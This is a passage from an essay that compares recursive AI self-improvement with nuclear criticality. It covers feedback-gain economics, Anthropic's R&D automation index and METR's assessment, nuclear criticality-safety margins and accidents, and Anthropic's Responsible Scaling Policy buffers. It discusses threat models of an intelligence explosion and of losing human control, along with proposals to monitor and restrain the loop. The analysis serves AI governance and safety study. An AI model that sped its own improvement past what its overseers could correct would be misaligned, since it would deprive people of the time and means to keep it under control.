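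This doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who criticize procedure without understanding. A committee that knew no physics would not have thought to use cadmium. But understanding alone wasn't enough, since the calculated size of the pile was too large and the daily measurements corrected it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed over a similar point in 2021. Christiano expected that very powerful AI would arrive before incredibly powerful AI and would already change the world noticeably. Yudkowsky replied that an almost critical pile had existed about an hour before the critical one, but that earlier nuclear systems had produced hardly any net power. He argued that a design can be 95% of the way to a breakthrough without having even a tenth of its effect.

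He is right about power. In November, someone who judged the pile by its usefulness, or by touching the bricks, would have noticed nothing and could have kept stacking. But the neutron count clearly showed that the pile was approaching criticality. Much of the evidence that AI developers learn from, such as accidents, misuse and economic effects, is more like the power output, because it reflects what a system has done in the world. Test scores are closer to the neutron count, although no theory identifies the score that corresponds to zero on Fermi's graph.

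One reader of the 2008 post pointed out that Fermi had a tested model that made a precise prediction about layer 57, while Yudkowsky had no such model. Yudkowsky was then arguing with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would advance, and the reader thought he sounded more like someone warning Fermi that something might upset his neat calculations. Another reader replied that Hanson had no mechanism like Fermi's either, only a rough line through several historical events.

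The team could use the foil readings to predict the point at which the reaction would sustain itself. Even perfect readings would not have shown how fast the reaction would grow beyond that point or how far past it the team could safely go. Both depended on delayed neutrons, which physicists had discovered in 1939 when they irradiated small samples of uranium and noticed that some neutrons kept coming after the source was gone.

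## AI research done by AI as a feedback loop

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. A better model speeds up the research, which produces the next better model sooner. The strength of this loop is called the *feedback gain*, and it is the closest thing in AI to the *k* that the Chicago team tracked while it was still below 1. If the gain passes 1, progress accelerates by itself. The gain is much harder to calculate than *k*, as Yudkowsky expected, but nine economists have worked out what it depends on and estimated it using rough numbers.

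### Multiplying around the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop with three quantities. *Algorithmic efficiency* doubles when a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. *Capability* is how able the models are. *Research effort* combines the work of human researchers, AI researchers and the computers that run experiments. Effort improves the algorithms, better algorithms raise capability, and more capable models add to the effort.

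Economists measure each link with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity is 0.5, 10% more input gives about 5% more output. Let $v$ be the percentage rise in capability from 1% better algorithmic efficiency, and $u$ the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more capability. The *return to research*, $r$, is the eventual percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. It already includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

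Suppose $v$ is 2, $u$ is 0.25 and $r$ is 1. A 1% improvement in the algorithms raises capability by 2%, which raises research effort by 0.5%, which improves the algorithms by another 0.5%. That brings a further 0.25%, and so on. The gain is what one trip around the loop returns for each 1% put in, so it is the product of the elasticities:

$$g = r\,u\,v.$$

If $g$ is above 1, each trip around the loop adds more than the last, and progress speeds up even if the company hires nobody and buys no more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. Because the elasticities multiply, a single low one is enough to prevent it. For example, if research depends on experiments that need scarce chips, better models add little to the effort, so $u$ and therefore $g$ are close to zero. In this model, machines able to design better machines might not set off an "intelligence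 explosion", because ideas could get harder to find faster than the machines improved. The mathematician I. J. Good assumed in 1965 that such machines would certainly set one off.

Other loops add to the gain. For instance, more capable models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave these economic loops out of their estimate, partly because they expect them to be slower.

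### Speeding up without running away

A loop with a gain below 1 still speeds up progress. The size of the effect follows from the model if the elasticities are constant and the computing power for training stays fixed. Let $a$ be the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and let $x$ be the growth in research effort that comes from outside the loop, mainly from hiring people and buying computers for experiments. AI adds $uva$ to the growth in effort, so in the long run

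$$a = r(x + uva), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a = \frac{rx}{1-g}.$$

Without the feedback, growth would be $rx$, so the feedback multiplies it by $1/(1-g)$.

| Gain *g* | Amplification 1/(1−*g*) | Growth that would otherwise be 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50% |

The formula that gives the steady number of neutrons in a subcritical pile here gives the speed of algorithmic progress. An AI industry with a gain of 0.8 improves its algorithms five times as fast as it would without the feedback, as long as it keeps adding researchers and chips.

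This model shows no critical slowing down while the outside inputs grow steadily, because growth recovers from a disturbance at a rate that doesn't depend on $g$. A company could learn more by holding its staff and computers constant and measuring how quickly progress slowed. From the same starting rate, growth would take five times as long to halve at a gain of 0.9 as at 0.5. This test resembles disturbing a lake and timing its recovery, but the company would have to stop expanding while its competitors carried on.

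### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and experimental computing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many test scores into one number. Each point counts as the same proportional rise in capability. Doubling the computing power used to train a model typically raises its score by about 4.5 points. If doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, $v$ is about 6.5.

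They have almost no evidence about $u$, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the gain to pass 1. The answer is anything above $1/6.5$, or about 0.15. At that value, each extra point on the index would make research about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 models.

They then compare this with a longer stretch of progress. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. In terms of the gain,

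$$g \approx 1 \times \frac{\ln 4}{16} \times 6.5 \approx 0.56.$$

This number could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their speed-up, and if it was really twofold, the gain is only 0.28. Thomas Kwa, of the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, didn't rely on engineers' own estimates. He inferred a speed-up of more than twofold for individual researchers from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before.

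An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect $u$ to be rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight points brought a 1.33-fold speed-up and the last eight a threefold one, the total is still fourfold, but the gain is now 0.89.

The return to research matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Putting them into the same formula, with everything else unchanged, gives these results:

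| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research *r* | Gain *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 1.18 |

With the highest estimate, progress would already be sustaining itself. However, research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower $r$. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Published figures can therefore put $r$ on either side of 1. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

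There is some evidence that AI agents doing research run out of easy improvements. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but the returns on their work fell off much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts. If software runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, so the feedback loop's gain might pass 1 for a while and then drop back.

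Companies hold most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024, and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models as researchers. They found no public data on the last of these. They also want a randomised trial that measures how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model. An easier request is for companies to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

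### How long one trip takes

The gain measures how much each trip around the loop adds, but not how long the trip takes. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the *generation time* in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), borrowing the term from population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He thinks earlier work neglected it and so made the most extreme kind of growth look too easy.

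That work usually treats improvement as continuous. Let $A$ be an AI system's capability, and suppose it grows at a rate of $A^2$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^2.$$

If $A$ starts at 1, the solution is $A = 1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at $t = 1$. Mathematicians call this a *singularity*. But a developer has to finish one improvement before using it to make the next. If each round takes a fixed time and adds $A^2$ to $A$, then $A$ goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Growth this fast would be alarming, but it never reaches infinity, because only a limited number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

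A singularity requires the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on computers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the speed is infinite. Now suppose no round can take less than a month. The fifth doubling takes six weeks, and every later one takes a month. There is no singularity, but speed still grows about 4,000-fold a year.

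Ord thinks a lower limit of this kind is very likely. Some loops, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but training a better model takes months and designing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the process, so he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. The slow stages would therefore slow growth much as delayed neutrons slow a reactor's, but only if the fast loops can't sustain growth on their own.

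This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because the self-sustaining acceleration they describe does not require infinite growth. But Ord cautions that no gain measured over a limited range can settle whether growth would run to infinity, because that depends on how the loop behaves at every future level of capability. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He suggests requiring developers to report their generation times, especially for the first long stage of training and for later training by trial and error.

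### Signs of acceleration inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did not run any measured area entirely on its own.

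Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and had Claude study how much AI contributed to each, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Separate Claude models then gave the ratings. Anthropic therefore used its own models to rate their own importance, which is a weakness even if the ratings are honest. The cut-off between "collaborated" and "led" also matters. If Claude improved steadily at many similar tasks, they could all cross it within a few months, much as a steady gain in accuracy can look like a sudden jump when only perfect answers count.

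The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the work produces better models. Claude might lead a quarter of the tasks yet speed up research only slightly if people still had to choose the experiments and wait for the results.

Anthropic tests more directly whether progress has sustained a twofold acceleration. Its published figure for the model Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times the earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration,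 and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that its benchmarks favour tasks with answers that are easy to check. Outsiders can't examine the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

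A single invention can also speed up AI progress without starting a feedback loop, just as one delivery of purer graphite raised *k* in Chicago without making the pile critical. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

If the earlier formula applied exactly, a doubling caused entirely by feedback would mean a gain of 0.5, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would mean gains between 0.23 and 0.67. These estimates are rough because AI was already helping before October 2025 and the formula describes long-run growth with fixed training compute. Still, they suggest that Anthropic's models could meet the twofold test well before progress became self-sustaining.

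In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate, that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. The gain would stay below 1 only if that speed-up were spread over more than 16 points on Epoch's index. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff answered quickly and a person can work much faster without the whole company doing so.

### A speed limit for an unknown gain

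Whether the gain exceeds 1 does not determine whether people keep control of AI. A burst of progress in one kind of software could push the gain above 1 while people could still correct every system involved. At a gain of 0.8, developers could still reach a dangerous level of capability by continuing to add researchers and chips. Ord points out that if AI sped up research tenfold without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year. METR made a related criticism in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, arguing that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

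The gain matters to the unrecoverable threshold mainly because it affects how much time people have. Cunningham and colleagues expect a sudden acceleration to make AI systems with the wrong goals more dangerous, because researchers and institutions would have less time to put safeguards in place. However, people could know the gain exactly and still not know the level of capability at which correction stops working. The gain can also change with every new model, whereas the properties of a graphite brick stayed the same once the crew had laid it.

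In GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), Alan Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, therefore propose both monitoring and restraining the loop. They want independent auditors working inside the leading companies. They also want governments to require those companies to report how far they have automated research, how fast their models are improving, how they divide research spending and whether they use AI to make high-stakes research decisions. This would fill some of the gaps in the economists' data. The public now depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

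Chan and colleagues suggest restraining the loop with a speed limit on capability growth and safety requirements that developers must meet before continuing. They also want ways to shut down high-stakes experiments, and international agreements that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind.

Regulators could apply a speed limit without knowing the gain, but they would still have to measure the speed. METR had eleven weeks of access to internal data, but its range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether Anthropic would have kept to a limit of twice the old pace. Generation time also makes enforcement harder, because a developer learns how capable a model is only by training it, which can take months. A single training run could therefore take a company from well below the limit to well above it.

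## Rules that keep uranium below criticality

Unlike the Chicago physicists, who wanted their pile to go critical, operators of plants that process uranium and plutonium try to prevent criticality. Their workers may stand within arm's reach of enough material to sustain a chain reaction, and few of them are experts in the physics. Engineers therefore work out limits in advance that keep the multiplication factor *k* below 1 by a set margin. The plants have decades of experience with such limits, including a detailed record of when the limits failed.

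In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses fuel plants, but much of the technical detail comes from industry standards. The main one, ANSI/ANS-8.1, covers work done outside reactors using *fissile* material, which can sustain a chain reaction. Its companion, ANSI/ANS-8.24, *Validation of Neutron Transport Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculations* (American Nuclear Society, 2017), adds detail on checking computer calculations.

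### Mass, shape, concentration and water

The simplest control is to limit the mass of fissile material in one place. Plants often set the limit below half the smallest mass that could go critical, so that loading a vessel twice by mistake doesn't cause an accident.

Shape matters because neutrons escape through the surface, and a thin or flat vessel has a lot of surface for its volume. McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000), in *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision*, reconstructed past accidents using measured curves for different shapes. On those curves, a cylinder of solution a fifth as deep as it is wide needs about three and a half times as much fissile material to go critical as a sphere does. If a vessel is narrow enough, it stays subcritical however full it is, so operators don't have to weigh the material. Engineers call this *favourable geometry*.

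Another way to prevent criticality is to limit the uranium's concentration. Below about 12 grams of uranium-235 (the isotope that fissions most readily) per litre of water, no volume of solution can go critical, because the water absorbs too many neutrons. But uranium can settle to the bottom of a tank or pass into another liquid, so the concentration in one place can rise without anyone adding uranium.

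Water also slows neutrons down, as the graphite did in Chicago, and slower neutrons are more likely to cause fission. Even surrounded by water, more than 20 kg of solid uranium-235 is needed to go critical, but about 0.8 kg is enough when dissolved in the right amount of water. Plants that handle dry uranium therefore control *moderation*, which mostly means keeping water out.

### Two unlikely changes at once

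A single control can fail, so engineers follow the *double contingency principle*. They design each process so that at least two unlikely, independent changes in conditions must occur at the same time before a criticality accident is possible. The NRC requires new plants to follow this principle and separately requires that accidents with severe consequences be highly unlikely. In *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements*, Tripp asks whether meeting the first requirement is enough to meet the second.

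The answer depends a lot on whether the changes are independent. Suppose each of two changes happens on one working day in 1,000. If they are independent, they coincide on one day in a million. But if the cause of the first also produces the second one time in ten, they coincide on about one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

An accident at the Siberian Chemical Combine in January 1963 shows how a check can fail. The plant recovered uranium from waste in vessels whose shape gave no protection against criticality. The only control was a limit of 400 g of uranium in the dissolving vessel, and enforcing it relied on a chemical analysis of the waste. A supervisor recorded a result as 18 grams of uranium per kilogram instead of 180. Workers then loaded 7 kg of waste, which they believed contained 126 g of uranium. It contained about 1,260 g.

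An operator later phoned the laboratory for a measurement of the dissolved uranium, which should have exposed the mistake. The laboratory gave the result for a different vessel, whose solution happened to be ten times weaker, so the number looked right. The next supervisor reused the supposedly weak solution to dissolve a second batch, which had the same recording error, and the liquid went critical with 2,520 g of uranium in the collection vessel. Nobody died, but two unrelated mistakes had defeated both the control and the check on it.

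### From 1 down to 0.937

To set a limit on *k* itself, engineers need to calculate it, using computer programs that simulate how neutrons travel, scatter and cause fissions. The calculated values are close but not exact, mostly because the programs rely on measurements of how neutrons interact with atoms, and those measurements contain errors.

Analysts measure the error by running the program on *benchmark experiments*, in which physicists brought known materials to criticality in a laboratory, so the true *k* was 1. If the program gives 0.995 on average, it has a *bias* of 0.005 in the dangerous direction, because it makes a critical system appear slightly subcritical. Without the benchmarks, analysts could not detect this bias from the program's output.

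NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* builds the limit by subtraction. If $b$ is the amount by which the program underestimates *k*, $u$ the uncertainty in that amount, and $m$ an administrative margin for whatever the analysts have missed, then

$$k_{\text{limit}} = 1 - b - u - m - e.$$

The last term, $e$, is an extra margin for systems unlike the benchmarks, and is zero for systems that resemble them. With a bias of 0.005, an uncertainty of 0.008 and a margin of 0.05, the limit is

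$$1 - 0.005 - 0.008 - 0.05 = 0.937.$$

The calculated *k* has to stay below this limit in normal operation and in every credible abnormal condition. Many of the programs simulate random neutron paths, so each result has a statistical error, and analysts add twice the standard deviation to the result before comparing it with the limit. With a standard deviation of 0.001, a result of 0.934 passes and 0.936 fails.

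The rule is deliberately lopsided. If a program overestimates *k*, the analyst treats the bias as zero and takes no credit for it.

The familiar ceiling of 0.95 comes from the administrative margin of 0.05. It applies to *k* after correction for bias and uncertainty, so in this example it is equivalent to a ceiling of 0.937 on the program's output.

The ceiling also has to be read with its conditions. For spent fuel in a power plant's storage pool, US rules require a *k* of at most 0.95 when the racks hold the most reactive fuel allowed and pure water fills the pool. The operator must show this at a 95% probability and a 95% confidence level. Operators that rely on boron dissolved in the water to absorb neutrons may count it towards meeting the 0.95 limit, but *k* must still stay below 1 without the boron. For new fuel in dry racks, the ceiling is 0.98 when a thin mist or foam moderates neutrons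 as effectively as possible.

The 0.05 margin is not set by a law of physics. The NRC accepts a smaller margin if the plant can justify it, but never one below 0.02. The justification depends on how much *k* changes when conditions in the plant change, and on how well the plant can control those conditions. For instance, a margin of 0.02 would be reasonable if a half-inch error in a container's size would change *k* by 0.01 and anyone could see the error.

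NRC staff guidance in the Federal Register (2006) distinguishes a margin in *k* from a margin in physical quantities such as mass. The two can look very different. Under the Chicago pile formula for a sphere, with a $k_\infty$ of 1.7 (plausible for a solution of enriched uranium), a *k* of 0.95 corresponds to about 83% of the critical mass, so adding a fifth more solution would use up the entire margin.

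### Where the benchmarks run out

A program's bias depends on which materials are present and how fast the neutrons are moving, so an analyst can use a benchmark to estimate bias only for similar systems. The conditions the benchmarks cover are called the *validated range*. For uranium with 18.8% uranium-235, NRC recommends experiments using uranium with between about 14% and 24%, and with neutrons in the same energy range as in the plant. NRC's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* (2025) notes that experiments with thick steel around the fuel may not be a good check on thin steel panels between the fuel assemblies, even though both are steel.

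The required margin also depends on the number of benchmarks. One simple method takes the lowest *k* that the program gave for any benchmark as the worst case. If 5% of similar systems would give a lower result, the chance that $n$ benchmarks all miss that 5% is $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$. An analyst therefore needs 59 benchmarks to be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar systems do no worse than the worst one tested. With 19 benchmarks, the confidence is only 62%, and NRC recommends subtracting a further 0.03 from the limit. With fewer than ten, it tells analysts to get more data.

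The bias can change outside the validated range. If a program underestimates *k* by 0.002 for uranium with 2% uranium-235 and by 0.005 at 5%, a straight-line trend would put the bias at 0.020 for 20% and lower the limit in the earlier example from 0.937 to 0.922. But no experiment has shown that the trend stays straight that far, so the analyst has to subtract an extra margin. NRC's older guide normally treats even 5% to 10% beyond the tested range as a large extrapolation that needs extra margin. Thousands of criticality experiments exist, so analysts can often avoid extrapolating by finding better benchmarks.

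The margin doesn't cover process upsets, which the plant has to analyse separately. NRC also warns that extra margin can't make up for a poor description of the system. Even an accurate program is of little use if the analyst enters the wrong contents for a tank.

### Seven batches in one tank

This is roughly what happened at Tokaimura, northeast of Tokyo, on 30 September 1999. The company JCO had a small building there that it used for about two months a year. Three workers were preparing uranium solution for an experimental reactor called Joyo. The uranium was 18.8% uranium-235, and the licence limited them to 2.4 kg of uranium at a time.

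Under the approved procedure, workers dissolved each batch in a special tank, then collected the solution in tall, narrow columns with favourable geometry. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999), JCO changed the procedure in 1996 without asking the regulator. Its workers began dissolving the uranium in stainless steel buckets, which saved about an hour.

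The workers in 1999 departed even from the company's own version. Instead of using the columns, they poured the solution by hand into a precipitation tank 45 cm wide and 61 cm high. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, they chose the tank because it was easier to empty and had a stirrer to mix the batches evenly. The tap under the columns was only about 10 cm above the floor, which made it awkward to fill the product bottles.

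The workers poured in four batches on 29 September and two more the next morning. The radiation alarms sounded at about 10:35, while one worker was pouring in the seventh batch and a colleague held the funnel. The tank then held about 16.6 kg of uranium, almost seven times the limit.

The volume was about 45 litres, which would have been far below critical in the columns. In the tank, the liquid formed a compact cylinder about 28 cm deep. In a column 17.5 cm wide, it would stand nearly 1.9 m tall and have 50% more surface for neutrons to escape through.

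On paper the plant had two protections. The mass limit kept the tank safe, and the shape of the columns made it safe to combine batches there. The decision to combine the batches in the tank removed both protections. A designer who counted them as independent would have assumed that an accident required two separate failures.

After an initial burst, heat and gas bubbles made the uranium solution less dense, which pushed *k* back down, and the reaction settled at a low level without an explosion. It continued for about 20 hours, partly because water in the tank's cooling jacket reflected escaping neutrons back into the uranium.

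JCO had no plan for a criticality accident, which its licence described as not credible. The building therefore had no criticality alarm, only general radiation alarms, and experts had to bring neutron detectors from nearby nuclear sites. The authorities evacuated 161 people from within about 350 m and advised some 310,000 to stay indoors. From 02:35 the next morning, small teams took turns at the pipes outside the building to drain the jacket. Opening the valve released only a little water, so they broke the pipe and then forced the rest out with argon gas. The reaction stopped at around 06:30, and workers then pumped in boric acid to keep it from restarting. The total number of fissions corresponds to about one milligram of uranium by the usual conversion.

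The worker who held the funnel died 82 days later, and the one who poured the solution died after 210 days. The third, who was at a desk a few metres away, left hospital after almost three months.

McLaughlin and colleagues list the likely causes as a weak understanding of criticality at every level of the company, pressure to work more efficiently, and a belief shared by JCO and its regulator that such an accident was not a realistic possibility. NRC staff reviewed the accident, concluded that NRC oversight made a similar one unlikely at American plants, and recommended no changes. That conclusion may well be right, but JCO's regulator had also been confident that such an accident would not happen.

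### What went wrong in 22 accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues' review (LA-13638) describes 60 criticality accidents up to 1999. Of these, 38 happened in research reactors or experiments, where people were approaching criticality on purpose, and 22 happened in process plants, where nobody intended to approach it. The process-plant accidents killed nine people, and three survivors lost limbs. All but one of the 22 involved liquids, and none happened in storage or transport, where the material is not moved or strict rules apply.

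Every one of the 22 had several causes, and in every one the dominant cause was human. Equipment failure played a minor part at most. McLaughlin and colleagues found no accident that resulted from an analyst's faulty calculation. The excesses over the mass limit were sometimes enormous:

| Accident | Material in the vessel | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mayak, 1953 | 0.84 kg of plutonium | 1.7 |
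| Mayak, September 1962 | 1.32 kg of plutonium | about 3 |
| Siberian Chemical Combine, January 1963 | 2.52 kg of uranium | 6.3 |
| Tokaimura, 1999 | 16.6 kg of uranium | 6.9 |

In 1953, workers at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, filled a vessel that was listed as empty in the log. In 1962, staff there loaded waste that they assumed was about 1% plutonium but was much richer.

A margin of 0.05 in *k* covers errors of a few per cent in a theory that physicists know well. In these cases the theory was correct, but people had put more material into the vessel than the limit allowed, or had used a vessel of the wrong shape. The margin would have been far too small to compensate for those mistakes.

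The margin in *k* still has value, since it may have absorbed many analysts' errors that never led to an accident report. But the record suggests that a plant with a good theory gains more from controlling what people do than from another 0.01 of margin. AI developers who leave a safety buffer below a capability threshold have the same problem with people, and they also lack a good theory of where that threshold lies.

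Wrong assumptions also made some accidents harder to stop. In December 1963, the Siberian plant had another accident, in a vessel whose level sensor worked only in liquids that conduct electricity. An organic solvent carrying uranium entered the vessel. The solvent barely conducts, so it built up without triggering the sensor until the vessel went critical. Workers added a cadmium solution to absorb the neutrons, but it didn't mix with the solvent. When they began to siphon liquid from the bottom of the vessel, the solvent sank back into a more compact shape and went critical again.

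Plants had no recorded accidents for roughly the first decade, probably because they handled little material. As production grew, accidents became more frequent, and around 1960 the Soviet Union and the United States each had about one a year, so the early record was a poor guide to later risk. The rate then fell to about one every ten years. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), the last American accident was in 1978 and the last reported anywhere was at Tokaimura. Plants could learn from these accidents because each one did little damage outside the site and later workers could read about it.

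The Soviet plants hired criticality specialists, wrote standards and, above all, replaced their vessels with narrow ones. A narrow vessel prevents criticality even when the log is wrong or the operator is in a hurry. Nearly all the process vessels had an unfavourable shape before the first accident, and by 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of them.

Someone has to check that a narrow tank stays narrow. A plant at Novosibirsk had a criticality accident in 1997 in two flat tanks designed to be 10 cm thick inside. Over the years they had bulged to as much as 13.2 cm, and about 24 kg of uranium had built up in them. The plant had changed its criticality limits for the process 13 years earlier, and the regulator didn't know.

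## AI developers' capability thresholds and safety buffers

Leading AI companies have written rules somewhat like a nuclear fuel plant's, promising stronger safeguards at each capability threshold. Some also leave a *safety buffer*, a gap between the threshold and the test result at which they act. The companies set these levels themselves, and they have nothing like the experiments that fuel plants use to determine where criticality lies. Anthropic first set a buffer of a definite size but dropped it after 13 months.

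### A sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, described a series of AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic's model at the time, Claude 2, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

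A model could pass a threshold between two tests, so Anthropic limited how far a model could advance before being tested again. It measured progress in *effective compute*, roughly the computing power needed to train an equally able model without better methods. It promised to test after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

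Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of 1, so the tests trigger at 1/6. In the worst case, a model is just below 1/6 at one test and its effective compute quadruples by the next, reaching about 0.67. It can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous, and Anthropic wanted that margin so that training could continue during the tests.

A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. At that pace, the whole sixfold buffer lasts about six months. The last factor of 1.5 lasts

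$$\frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 35} \approx 0.11 \text{ years},$$

or about six weeks.

### Giving up the number

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the 2024 version, writing that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

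Anthropic also began testing every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. This is a reasonable trade, but it allows more improvement between tests. The company informally estimated that improvements after the main stage of training, such as better fine-tuning and prompting, were equivalent to a threefold increase in effective compute each year, or 1.3-fold over three months and 1.7-fold over six. Together with a fourfold increase from training, these improvements could raise effective compute 5.3-fold between tests on the old schedule and 6.9-fold on the new one. The latter would have exceeded the sixfold buffer.

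Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement for a written case that each new model was far enough below every threshold. As an earlier checkpoint for the automation of AI research, it also tested whether models could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that couldn't do those tasks was very unlikely to be able to replace a researcher. But by February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that it had become hard to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

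That month Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the safeguards the company plans to apply whatever other companies do. It also lists stricter ones that the company recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. If all competitors with such models can show that their risks are contained, it promises to match their safeguards, and to delay if it can't yet do so. Neither promise applies if a competitor has such a model and can't show that its risks are contained.

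Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the leading models. A fuel plant doesn't face this problem, because shutting down to replace a tank doesn't make the plant next door more dangerous. But every AI developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause.

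The company also had practical reasons. It found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid, and Anthropic says in its announcement of the new version that capability levels set in advance turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but no test could settle whether they had passed it. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would help the industry agree about AI risks, but such uncertain results made a weak case for joint action.

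The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on for important decisions. An author at Anthropic, giving a personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answers that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The 2024 version included this warning in a footnote. But its first page described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so people understandably took the policy as a firm promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes the earlier policy as a commitment to pause.

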